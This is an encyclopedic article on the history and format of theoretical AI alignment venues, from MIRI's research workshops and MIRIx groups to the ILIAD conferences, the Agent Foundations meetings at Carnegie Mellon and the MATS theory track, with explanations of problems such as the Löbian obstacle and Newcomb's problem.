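# Conferences, Workshops and Training Programmes in Theoretical AI Alignment

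## What is theoretical alignment research, and why were its researchers scattered?

Theoretical AI alignment is mathematical and philosophical work on how to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers rely mainly on definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments, and use experiments to support them. The field is small, and since the late 2010s many of its researchers have worked in small nonprofits, in university departments of other subjects, or alone on grants. A handful of conferences, workshops and training programmes bring them together, including the yearly ILIAD conference in Berkeley, a smaller series of meetings on agents, and the mentored research fellowship MATS.

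### The alignment problem and what a theorist does about it

The developers of a modern AI system choose a measure of good performance and adjust the system's parameters until it scores well. This determines how the system behaves on the training examples, but not what it will aim at in other situations. The alignment problem is how to get those aims right. According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), the term originally meant the problem of "pointing an AI in a direction". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) compared training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced brains that pursue things that only tended to go along with spreading genes, and people now use birth control. A trained system could likewise end up with aims that its developers never chose, and the mismatch would matter more in a more capable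 system.

Soares called the theorist's response "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say coherently what happens when one adds eight to it, but a student today can because Georg Cantor and others have since supplied the concepts. Soares thought that people still lacked the concepts to talk coherently about things such as "optimization" and "aiming".

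One example is the question of when one reasoning process can justifiably trust another, which is central to Abram Demski's research. Demski starts from the premise that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. Demski writes that past observation is a weak argument for trusting an intelligent agent, because the agent can break a pattern that has held so far, often deliberately. Demski therefore looks for general conditions of trust, starting with an agent that has to trust itself, for instance because it can rewrite its own code or build a successor.

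Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes even this case hard. Suppose an agent reasons within a formal system T and takes an action only when T proves the action safe. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". Because it cannot foresee every action, it has to accept in general that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P itself. A system that accepted the sentence for every P would therefore prove every P, including the false ones. A consistent agent of this kind can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, and their successors would have to be weaker still.

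Soares listed this "Löbian obstacle" among the problems that his institute had been early to state, and reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the self-trust problem. Real agents are more complicated because they learn, hold probabilistic beliefs, and run out of computing time. The theory track that MATS ran in autumn 2026 still posed the question for such agents: "When should one boundedly rational learning-theoretic process come to trust another?" Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that an answer could be used to find conditions under which AI systems will want to keep their safety-relevant properties when they modify themselves, and to tell people when they may rely on an AI system.

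### The strands of the field

Demski's question belongs to agent foundations, the branch that studies what agents are and how they reason, decide and trust one another. Its first research agenda was Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, from 2014. It covers problems including decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted) and Vingean reflection (how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself).

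Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which approaches similar questions with computational learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and time a learner needs to perform well. According to Arb Research (2025), a group that reviews technical AI safety each year, the plan is to find a theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want, define what it means for two such agents to be aligned, and derive formal training requirements from that definition.

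Singular learning theory studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a model with d parameters fitted to n examples has a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n. Sumio Watanabe showed that for these models a different number, usually smaller, replaces d/2. Researchers estimate a local version of this number while a network trains. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) names it as one candidate for distinguishing training runs with different outcomes, such as memorising and generalising.

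Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and others developed, describes what an optimal predictor of a random process has to remember. The predictor can treat two histories as the same whenever they lead to the same forecast. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai have applied the theory to language models, and their group in MATS builds on the discovery that networks trained to predict the next token represent the predictor's states of belief as a geometric pattern in their activations.

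Researchers on causal incentives diagram the causes and effects surrounding an agent's decision to work out which parts of the world the agent has reason to influence. Debate is a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge who could not settle the matter alone. It rests on the hope that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, and theorists try to establish the rules under which that holds. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) credits debate to Geoffrey Irving and places it among three related oversight proposals that circulated around 2018.

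These strands have little mathematics in common. A logician who studies self-trust and a geometer who studies the parameter space of neural networks may have learned from entirely different textbooks, and their daily work would not bring them together.

### How the work dispersed

Research on agent foundations began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute took up the alignment problem around 2003. In 2013 it began to focus on agent foundations and on helping the young field outside MIRI get off to a good start, and it held workshops for mathematicians in those years. Much of the discussion happened on web forums, first LessWrong and from 2018 the more selective Alignment Forum, so contributors did not need to live near Berkeley.

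In a snapshot of the field from mid-2022, Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 3,201 articles into five clusters, based on numerical representations of their titles and abstracts. The largest and oldest cluster, which they labelled "alignment foundations", had 988 articles. Its five most prolific authors, including Demski, are credited with 444 of them, or 45%, though the true share is a little lower if the tally counts joint articles once for each author. Forum articles in general tended to list one author or a small team, partly because the forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019.

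By then the focus of the wider field had shifted to a more pragmatic and empirical approach, which Ngo dates to around the founding of OpenAI in 2015. He names *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, as an early step. Paul Christiano, who had co-written agent foundations papers, supplied many of the arguments for this approach. He held that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so researchers could start working on aligning such systems immediately. From 2017, work on trained models grew quickly.

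In *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations, "Foundations and strategy" falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The decline is believable, but its exact size is not, because the first figure rests on only nine events and the compiler covered recent years in more detail than early ones. The category also includes forecasting, value learning and broad reasoning about global risks. Theorists may have kept writing even as their share of events fell. Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment articles rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, and that foundations was still the largest cluster, although their count gives a short forum post the same weight as a full paper.

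MIRI itself moved away from theoretical alignment research in stages. In 2017 it began a second programme, heavy on engineering, and by November 2018 it was keeping new results private by default. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it. According to a later update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI scaled back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards public awareness and governance in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* reports that public communication and policy change had become the top priority because the leadership no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time.

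At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI's leadership had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a self-governing group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a commenter speaking for MIRI's side explained that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, and added that they personally thought the work's existence was a net good. One critic there found the decision odd for an organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development, arguing that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the time to work on the unsolved problems.

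Whether the field was right to move on depends largely on whether theory can guide the alignment of trained systems. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued at FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from how developers train and deploy modern systems. Ngo thinks earlier writers were wrong to treat an understanding of intelligence only as a way to build a different kind of AI from scratch, because it might also help align the neural networks that companies will build regardless. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics are best placed to answer Shah's criticism because researchers in both areas study trained networks, while agent foundations is further from answering it.

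### What a scattered field lacks

Demski's case shows some of the difficulties. Demski is based in Grand Rapids, according to the MATS profile, far from the old office in Berkeley. In August 2024, more than a month after losing the job, Demski had no new funding and had opened a page for small monthly donations. Much of the year had gone to the decision about the team and then to applications. Several former MIRI members applied for money together through a new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network. It received relatively little, according to a comment under the newsletter, and individual applications remained the likely route to funding. These grants run out, and each renewal takes time from research.

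No standard degree prepares people for this work. MATS has found strong candidates for its theory track in mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. Demski tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, because a philosopher with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce proofs and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI had only known how to use a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician for its older research.

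The field also has no long-established journal of its own. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on the preprint server arXiv, so a theorist's readers are mostly other forum users, and no editor has to find a referee. Work done in private gets even less feedback, and Demski came away from MIRI with the impression that secrecy slows research because nobody outside can respond to it.

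A conference or programme can help with these problems in four ways, which are also fair criteria for judging any venue. It can find people who have the rare mix of skills but may never have heard of the field. It can teach them what no degree covers. It can keep researchers in contact after they return to different cities. It can also give them a chance to have their proofs and definitions checked by people competent to object.

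The table lists recent venues. Attendance figures for the first ILIAD, Agent Foundations 2026 and AENEID are the organisers' expectations, announced in ILIAD (2024), Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) and ILIAD (2026). The figure for ODYSSEY comes from ILIAD's post-event page. Iliad, the umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, also runs the Iliad Intensive. An unconference is a meeting where attendees propose and lead most of the sessions.

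| Venue | Date | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD, Berkeley | 28 August–3 September 2024 | Unconference with organised topic tracks | 100+ |
| ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD | 2025 | Unconference | 100+ |
| Agent Foundations 2026, Carnegie Mellon University | 2–6 March 2026 | Specialist conference, third in its series | About 35 |
| Iliad Intensive, London | April 2026 | Course | One cohort |
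| AENEID, the third ILIAD, Berkeley | 3–7 August 2026 | Unconference | 150–200 |
| MATS theory track | 28 September–4 December 2026 | Ten-week mentored fellowship | At least eight mentoring groups |

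## How did MIRI's workshops and local groups recruit mathematicians?

From 2012 to 2018, MIRI ran small workshops, usually lasting a weekend or a week, where invited mathematicians and computer scientists worked on its open problems. It also added local groups, a summer programme and retreats for programmers. MIRI published attendance lists and yearly reviews, so readers can trace individuals from a first meeting to a job and compare later venues with that record.

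### The trial workshop and the 2013 series

MIRI held its first workshop, as an experiment, from 11 to 18 November 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, worked with Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, on a problem about truth. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false".

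Christiano arrived with the idea of using probabilities instead. The group looked for a way to assign a probability P to every sentence of a language that can express statements about P. They required that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the statement that it does has probability 1. Now take a sentence G that amounts to "my probability is below ½". If P(G) were above ½, the statement that it is would have probability 1, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below ½, the same reasoning would make it 1. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½. This causes no contradiction, because the system has access to its own probabilities only to within an interval, however narrow. According to MIRI (2013), the result suggested a similar way around Löb's theorem, the obstacle to self-trust, but nobody had explored it yet.

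Encouraged by this, MIRI held five workshops in 2013, the year it moved from public outreach to research. It wanted the workshops and its written descriptions of open problems to help it find people to hire, expose other researchers to its agenda, and make progress on the problems. Recruitment also mattered for how the results would eventually be used. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky expressed little hope of handing a pile of safety results to some unknown AI project 30 years later, because the people who understood the results would have to be there too.

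The April workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, only five of whom could stay throughout. MIRI wanted to try many problems at once and learn which were tractable and which people were likely to contribute. Cooperation between programs, which Patrick LaVictoire worked on, was one of the problems that progressed most. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will, then a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that blocks self-trust, that is enough to prove that both cooperate, so they do.

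In July, eight people spent a week on self-reflective agents and made less progress per day. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, their main result was a warning that a scheme can become certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" and still drive the probability of some true, more complex statements to zero. Eleven people worked on decision theory in September, another eleven met at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in November, and thirteen came to Berkeley in December.

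Thirty-five researchers took part, and seven more visited for a first day. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. From June to the end of the year, MIRI received 227 serious applications and judged 60 applicants promising, with 47 applications still to process. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop that year. The open application form thus brought in about a dozen people with whom MIRI had had little or no earlier contact, roughly a third of all participants.

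In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, counted all three goals as met but was disappointed by how little independent work followed from the exposure. He thought MIRI had made about as much public research progress in 2013 as in 2000–2012 combined. That was a low bar, since the earlier output consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He was also judging events he had organised, and he wrote too soon to know whether the participants would stay in the field.

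Muehlhauser gave three explanations for the disappointment. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. Established researchers often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it took more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. MIRI could pose many of its problems as ordinary mathematics, which would appeal to academics, but he thought that people who approached them that way could work all day on something closely related and produce nothing useful for AI.

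### The December 2013 workshop

The sixth workshop, counting the trial, ran from 14 to 20 December. Participants included John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, Will Sawin of Princeton, and Jeremy Hahn and Nate Ackerman of Harvard. Nik Weaver, who had written a response to MIRI's paper on self-trust, came on the first day and gave a tutorial on it.

One theme was logical uncertainty, in particular how an AI could learn about mathematics from examples. Benja Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) gives a test case. If there is evidence that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100, the probability that it holds for an arbitrary number in that range should be about 90%. Abram Demski's earlier proposal, the best available at the time, fails this test. In a comment on the post, a participant attributed part of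 the failure to priors that favour simplicity, which treat a huge number with a short description very differently from a random number of the same size. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes work with Christiano and others on an idealised mathematician who can keep only some sentences in memory.

The other theme was the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky's note on the "procrastination paradox" describes what can go wrong when an agent trusts its successors too readily. Each agent in a chain has to make sure that some agent eventually presses a button. If each can prove that a later one will press it, each can leave the job to the next, so no agent ever presses it.

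Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so this time participants wrote up their results during the week or in the days after. They produced seven short notes. MIRI lists three by Fallenstein and one each by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Hahn and Nisan Stiennon. Yudkowsky was then MIRI's only full-time researcher, and MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares four months later, so present and future staff wrote five of the seven. These counts may understate what the others did, since Hahn's note covers joint work.

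Baez published two blog posts about the workshop, and Fallenstein recommended one as an introduction to both themes. It reached people outside MIRI's circle. The blog post *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014) was written by someone who knew Baez's long-running column on mathematical physics. But Baez is on none of MIRI's later attendance lists. Of the 12 participants from outside MIRI in December 2013, six appear on a later list. The workshop recruited a few committed people but was less successful at keeping established academics involved.

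### From attendance lists to hires

MIRI held one research workshop in 2014. It described the nine participants as "all veterans of past workshops", and they included all four people from the 2012 trial. By then the series had produced a small working group whose members knew one another, but it admitted nobody new that year.

A year later MIRI opened to newcomers again, with six three-day introductory workshops. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) gives the aim as easing a "talent bottleneck". The six attendance lists name 40 visitors, and three of them, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, had joined MIRI by November 2017. Others contributed without joining. Jan Leike, who attended in 2013 and 2015, used reflective oracles, a MIRI tool, to solve a long-standing problem in game theory in a paper with two MIRI researchers.

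The table follows seven people whom MIRI hired. For April 2013 it relies on the planned attendance list.

| Researcher | Workshops before joining | Joined MIRI | Earlier or parallel route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April, July, November and December 2013 | April 2014 | Wrote about MIRI's problems on LessWrong in 2012 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | April 2014 | Studied textbooks from MIRI's recommended list |
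| Patrick LaVictoire | April and September 2013, May 2014 | March 2015 | Led the work on cooperating programs |
| Andrew Critch | April and July 2013 | September 2015 | Co-founded a partner organisation |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | December 2015 | Local group, then contract work for MIRI |
| Abram Demski | July 2013, June 2015, November 2016 | By November 2017 | Published on logical probability in 2012 |
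| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015, November 2016, March 2017 | By November 2017 | Led a local group in Waterloo |

A three-day workshop in November 2016 had 13 participants, most of them again veterans. Six already worked for MIRI, and three of the other seven joined within a year. The workshop of 20–22 July 2018 was for research interns from MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The MIRI interns included Alex Appel, who had come to a newcomers' workshop in March 2017 and later worked with Vanessa Kosoy, and Linda Linsefors, who later helped run AI Safety Camp.

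Attendance lists show that people met before MIRI hired them, but not what would have happened without the workshops. Fallenstein and Demski were already working on MIRI's problems before the first workshop, so their interest may have led to their invitations. Soares is a stronger case for MIRI's influence, because Muehlhauser writes that Soares could not have attended without first studying the recommended textbooks, though much of the credit in his case belongs to the reading list.

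MIRI's workshop and summer programme in 2015 may have settled Garrabrant's job offer, but MIRI already knew him. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) states that the summer events "directly resulted" in job offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018) starts earlier, in December 2013, when he described an idea about logical uncertainty to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from the local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same thing. They formed a local group in April 2014 and visited MIRI that August. Garrabrant was already a MIRI contractor when he attended his first workshop in May 2015. Bárász had attended the 2012 trial, and in mid-2016 he still only planned to join MIRI at some future date.

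The lists also contain mistakes. MIRI's page gives the same names for April and July 2013, although the April workshop had 12 participants and the July one had eight. It also repeats one list for two workshops in 2017. Some affiliations are out of date. The May 2014 list still has Fallenstein under Bristol and Soares under Google, a month after both had joined MIRI.

### MIRIx, the local groups

Garrabrant and Demski's group in Los Angeles was the first in MIRIx, a programme that reimbursed people for organising their own workshops. MIRI wanted to expose more people to the problems, and to find some to invite to its main workshops or hire. The requirements were light, and MIRI said a workshop could mean friends reading papers, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting to give tutorials.

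By early 2015, 14 groups were active, and MIRI counted around 85 people who had attended at least one meeting. It sponsored 36 MIRIx events that year and began paying particularly productive participants for part-time research. Most groups aimed to draw in beginners, but FHI hosted a MIRIx gathering in Oxford with established researchers such as Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Christiano.

*MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a meeting of four people in Waterloo, Canada, on 7 February 2015. They discussed three papers on logical uncertainty, mainly one by Christiano. They worked through the definition of Bregman divergence, a measure of how far apart two points are, and figured out why it makes sense to minimise it when updating probabilities. Eisenstat pointed out a flaw in priors closely related to one proposed by Fallenstein, and conjectured that Fallenstein's prior had it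 too. The papers drew on first-order logic, computability, information theory and optimisation. Eisenstat concluded that logic was the most important of these to learn and offered to lecture on it. *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* sets out a plan to begin with four chapters of a standard textbook. The group was teaching its members material that the field needed and that not all of them had studied in their degrees.

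Three months later, Eisenstat attended MIRI's first introductory workshop, where Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about proof length and counterfactual reasoning. Garrabrant revised the conjecture afterwards, and Eisenstat showed that both versions were false.

The Los Angeles group produced the best-known result. In 2014 Garrabrant set the group the "Benford test", which requires an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to statements whose truth looks random to any fast computation. For example, it should give a probability of about 30% that the first digit of some enormous number is 1. The group failed for six months, until Garrabrant found an ugly solution in March 2015. In February 2016, by then at MIRI, he saw that this test and another requirement, that probabilities settle into a coherent limit, were special cases of one condition. The condition treats probabilities as prices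 and requires that no gambler who starts with finite wealth can make unlimited returns by betting against them. Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor proved the core of the result the same day. This work became logical induction, MIRI's main advance on logical uncertainty.

Other members followed similar routes. Quinn Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of a MIRIx workshop that Maurmann hosted in Seattle, and Maurmann attended an introductory workshop the next May. Alex Mennen, the contact for Los Angeles, was a MIRI intern in 2018. MIRI did not publish what became of the other participants, so these cases do not give a success rate. Still, three future MIRI researchers (Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat) from a pool of about 85 is a good return on the money spent on some travel and dinners. MIRI had discontinued the programme by 2024.

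### Summer fellows and workshops for programmers

MIRI ran a longer summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The first lasted three weeks in July 2015 and aimed to help mathematicians and computer scientists contribute to alignment research. The programme grew more selective. MIRI (2018) reports over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017. The 2018 programme lasted two and a half weeks, was more mathematical than the previous one, and ended with participants publishing a burst of new analyses. MIRI thought it had also been better at starting lasting collaborations, but said so within weeks of the programme and did not name any. The fifth programme ran from 9 to 24 August 2019, and its announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019), promised several days of research on open questions alongside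 MIRI staff.

AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of shorter workshops, began in 2018. Participants spent four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, where they took lessons on reasoning and heard talks on AI risk. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. The organisers recruited largely from communities such as functional programming. Colm Ó Riain, who led MIRI's recruiting, told applicants that this series focused more on computer science and the summer programme more on mathematics.

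MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018, with about 15 people at each. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), one participant joined the staff, four became interns, about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, and several others went to different safety organisations. The one hire from roughly 120 participants in the first year was Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer from the self-driving car company Cruise. The series did little to find mathematicians for theoretical work, but that was not its main purpose.

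### What outlasted MIRI's recruiting

One objection to these events is that a single employer paid for them, so they depended on what it wanted. MIRI's change of emphasis in 2018 supports this. MIRI said in its review that the newer, engineering-heavy programme needed skills "a lot easier to hire for". It aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019 and spent much of its extra money on interns and the programmers' workshops. Mathematicians still had the summer programme, but they were no longer the main target.

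The programmers' workshops stopped with the pandemic in early 2020. CFAR staff later said they had not resumed mainly because MIRI had ended the research programmes it was recruiting for. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* confirms that, as of 2023, MIRI was not actively planning more workshops. The next research fellowship MIRI advertised was in a different field. William Brewer and Peter Barnett (2025) announced eight weeks of paid, mostly remote work with MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

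Depending on MIRI also had advantages while it lasted. MIRI could cover travel, pay promising people to work part-time and then offer them jobs, so a mathematician who became interested had a way to continue. An independent conference may keep running when one employer changes its plans, but it has to find that money elsewhere.

Much of what MIRI had built did not depend on its paid staff. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential analysis of how a trained system might acquire aims of its own, had five authors. Garrabrant worked at MIRI and Evan Hubinger had been an intern, but the other three were outside collaborators, including Vladimir Mikulik, the contact for MIRIx in Oxford. Kosoy, who came to an introductory workshop in 2015 and was a paid associate that year, went on to lead the learning-theoretic agenda. MIRI's guide to running a research group, first written for MIRIx, is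 still recommended on the programme's page, and Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points still serve as an introduction to the mathematics of agent foundations. When the agent foundations team left in 2024, its members could continue their research if they found grants, but they no longer had an institution to recruit and train new mathematicians.

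## What happens at the Iliad conferences and the smaller agent foundations workshops?

In June 2024, Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced ILIAD, a conference in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to alignment. Applications were already open when the agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of that month, and the conference suited the team's members. ILIAD became a yearly conference for all strands of the field. A smaller series, Agent Foundations, meets at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and concentrates on one strand. In late 2025, a mathematics institute in Sydney held a longer, six-week programme of lectures and seminars.

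### Why the organisers wanted breadth

In the 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, people who later organised ILIAD discussed how to strengthen the field. One participant argued that most accounts of how advanced AI could go wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people do not want, and that existing mathematical theories of agency do little to explain or prevent this. The participant thought better theories might be within reach because few people had looked for them, and so wanted many people with different expertise to try, hoping that a small fraction would find something fundamental.

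The others broadly agreed. One compared the approach to venture capital, where an investor backs a wide range of very specific projects. The participants also wanted to bring the projects together, because every theory of agency leaves out some detail and nobody knows beforehand which details matter. Researchers whose theories leave out different details can correct one another's work, but only if they talk.

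A conference also seemed a better way than an application form to reach senior academics. A professor of information theory is unlikely to join a training programme for beginners, and may not know that alignment has any use for information theory. The participants thought organisers would have to approach such people individually or meet them at workshops. They did not expect money to persuade senior academics, who would want to see that a problem was tractable, interesting and open to the methods they had spent years learning.

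One proposal, "Reverse MATS", was to send junior alignment researchers to assist experienced scientists in other fields. The assistants would know things that are familiar in alignment but easy for outsiders to miss, for example that a trained system need not adopt its training signal as its goal. Without this help, a busy scientist new to alignment could build a whole research plan on the mistaken assumption that it will.

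MIRI had found senior academics the hardest group to keep at its workshops. ILIAD made a better start with them. The confirmed speakers for its first conference included James Crutchfield, whose computational mechanics the field had borrowed. ILIAD (2025) cited game theory and cybernetics as earlier fields that had benefited from an initial conference followed by a journal.

### The first ILIAD

The first conference ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley. The organisers described it as a five-day conference, although the dates span seven days. They planned for more than 100 people, and about 120 came.

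Tickets were free, and participants could ask for help with travel and accommodation. Lighthaven could house some participants in shared rooms. The announcement does not name a funder.

ILIAD's organisers called its theme "ecumenical" and gave its goal as "finding the True Names of AI alignment". In the field's slang, a True Name is a mathematical definition that fits a concept so closely that it still holds when a powerful system optimises for it. Most measures become unreliable when optimised. Exam results, for example, are a fair measure of learning until teachers start teaching to the exam.

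The organisers planned five tracks, each with its own lead:

| Track | Lead | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics | Paul Riechers | How complex systems store and process information |
| Singular learning theory | Jesse Hoogland | The loss landscape of neural networks, studied with statistical mechanics, Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry |
| Agent foundations | Daniel Herrmann | How agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire, studied with economics, logic, decision theory and game theory |
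| Causal incentives | Tom Everitt | Causal models of agents and their incentives |
| "How It All Fits Together" | John Wentworth | Where the field has come from and where it is going |

Eleven speakers had confirmed when the announcement came out. Two of them, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, had attended MIRI's introductory workshops in 2015. Others had entered alignment by different routes. Daniel Murfet, for example, is a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory.

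### How an unconference day runs

At a typical unconference, the organisers put up a grid of rooms and times, and anyone present can claim a slot for a talk, a tutorial, a discussion or an unsolved problem. The other participants go to the sessions that interest them and leave any that don't. Most scientific conferences, by contrast, fix their programme months ahead.

ILIAD combined this with the tracks. The organisers admitted that freedom "can be scary" and promised plenty of organised sessions for people who did not want to plan their own days. Participants could follow all the tracks, one or two, or none.

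A mathematician who came for singular learning theory could, for example, spend the morning in Hoogland's track, hear about computational mechanics over lunch, and claim a room the next day to compare the two. Singular learning theory describes the region of parameter space that training has reached, while computational mechanics describes what a network has to keep track of to predict. Whether one theory constrains the other is a good question for a dozen people to discuss at a whiteboard, and a programme committee could not have scheduled that discussion in advance.

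However, such sessions may be poorly prepared, and a newcomer who does not know what the field has already tried would find it hard to propose one. For the second conference, the organisers planned to add some prepared material by offering featured talks to people whose papers had passed a first review for the conference's proceedings.

People had a loose idea of what could count as a session. In response to the 2024 announcement, one applicant promised to make citrus sodas on site and considered running two panels on how to make them, because one step takes hours.

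### ODYSSEY and AENEID

ILIAD (2025) announced the second conference, ODYSSEY, in April 2025. Applicants had about two months to apply, compared with less than four weeks the year before. The conference took place at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025.

The organisers again planned for more than 100 people. The conference's own page from after the event, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, also gives the figure as "100+", although the wiki's title and summary wrongly describe the conference as a policy meeting. ODYSSEY was therefore probably about as large as the first ILIAD, but the figure repeats the wording of the plan and may not come from a count.

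ODYSSEY covered the four mathematical strands of 2024 and added debate and scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The listed attendees included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work.

The later page lists 14 confirmed attendees. Six of them were also among the 11 speakers confirmed for 2024: Lucius Bushnaq, Hoogland, Murfet, Riechers, Adam Shai and Wentworth. Garrabrant and Crutchfield were on the April announcement's list but not the later one. Both lists served as publicity, so a missing name does not prove that someone stayed away.

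The eight new people had more varied backgrounds. Andrew Critch had attended MIRI's workshops in 2013. Simon DeDeo works at Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Emmett Shear was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in 2023.

About half of ILIAD's best-known speakers returned a year later, which is modest evidence that the conference keeps theorists in contact. The speaker lists don't cover the other hundred or so people at each conference, who had fewer other chances to meet. Of the six speakers who returned, all but Wentworth work mainly on trained neural networks.

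ILIAD planned its third conference, AENEID, for 150 to 200 people at Lighthaven from 3 to 7 August 2026. That would be at least a quarter more people than came in 2024. The topics were the same as for ODYSSEY, and tickets were again free. By then, the organisers were also running intensive courses (Iliad, 2026).

### The Agent Foundations series

Agent foundations was one of five tracks at the first ILIAD, but it takes up the whole week at Carnegie Mellon. ILIAD planned the meeting of 2–6 March 2026 for about 35 people and called it the third in the series. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to announce the first ILIAD, was one of the four people who announced this meeting.

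The second was probably the meeting of 3–7 March 2025, also at Carnegie Mellon, for which *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* offered 30 to 40 places. The first was presumably in 2023, since a commenter on that post wrote that "the 2023 conference was great". These sizes are all planned numbers, not attendance figures.

The 2025 organisers promised talks and breakout sessions and listed 17 possible topics. They also jokingly invited people to "precommit to precommit" and to refuse "acausal blackmail", references that only make sense to readers who know the literature. The 2026 organisers reduced the list to six headings: decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality (how well an agent can do with limited computing power).

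The 2025 list includes the rivalry between causal, evidential and logical decision theory, an example of the problems these meetings deal with. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and is right with probability p.

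An evidential reasoner treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005. A causal reasoner replies that the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so taking both gives $1,000 more whatever they hold.

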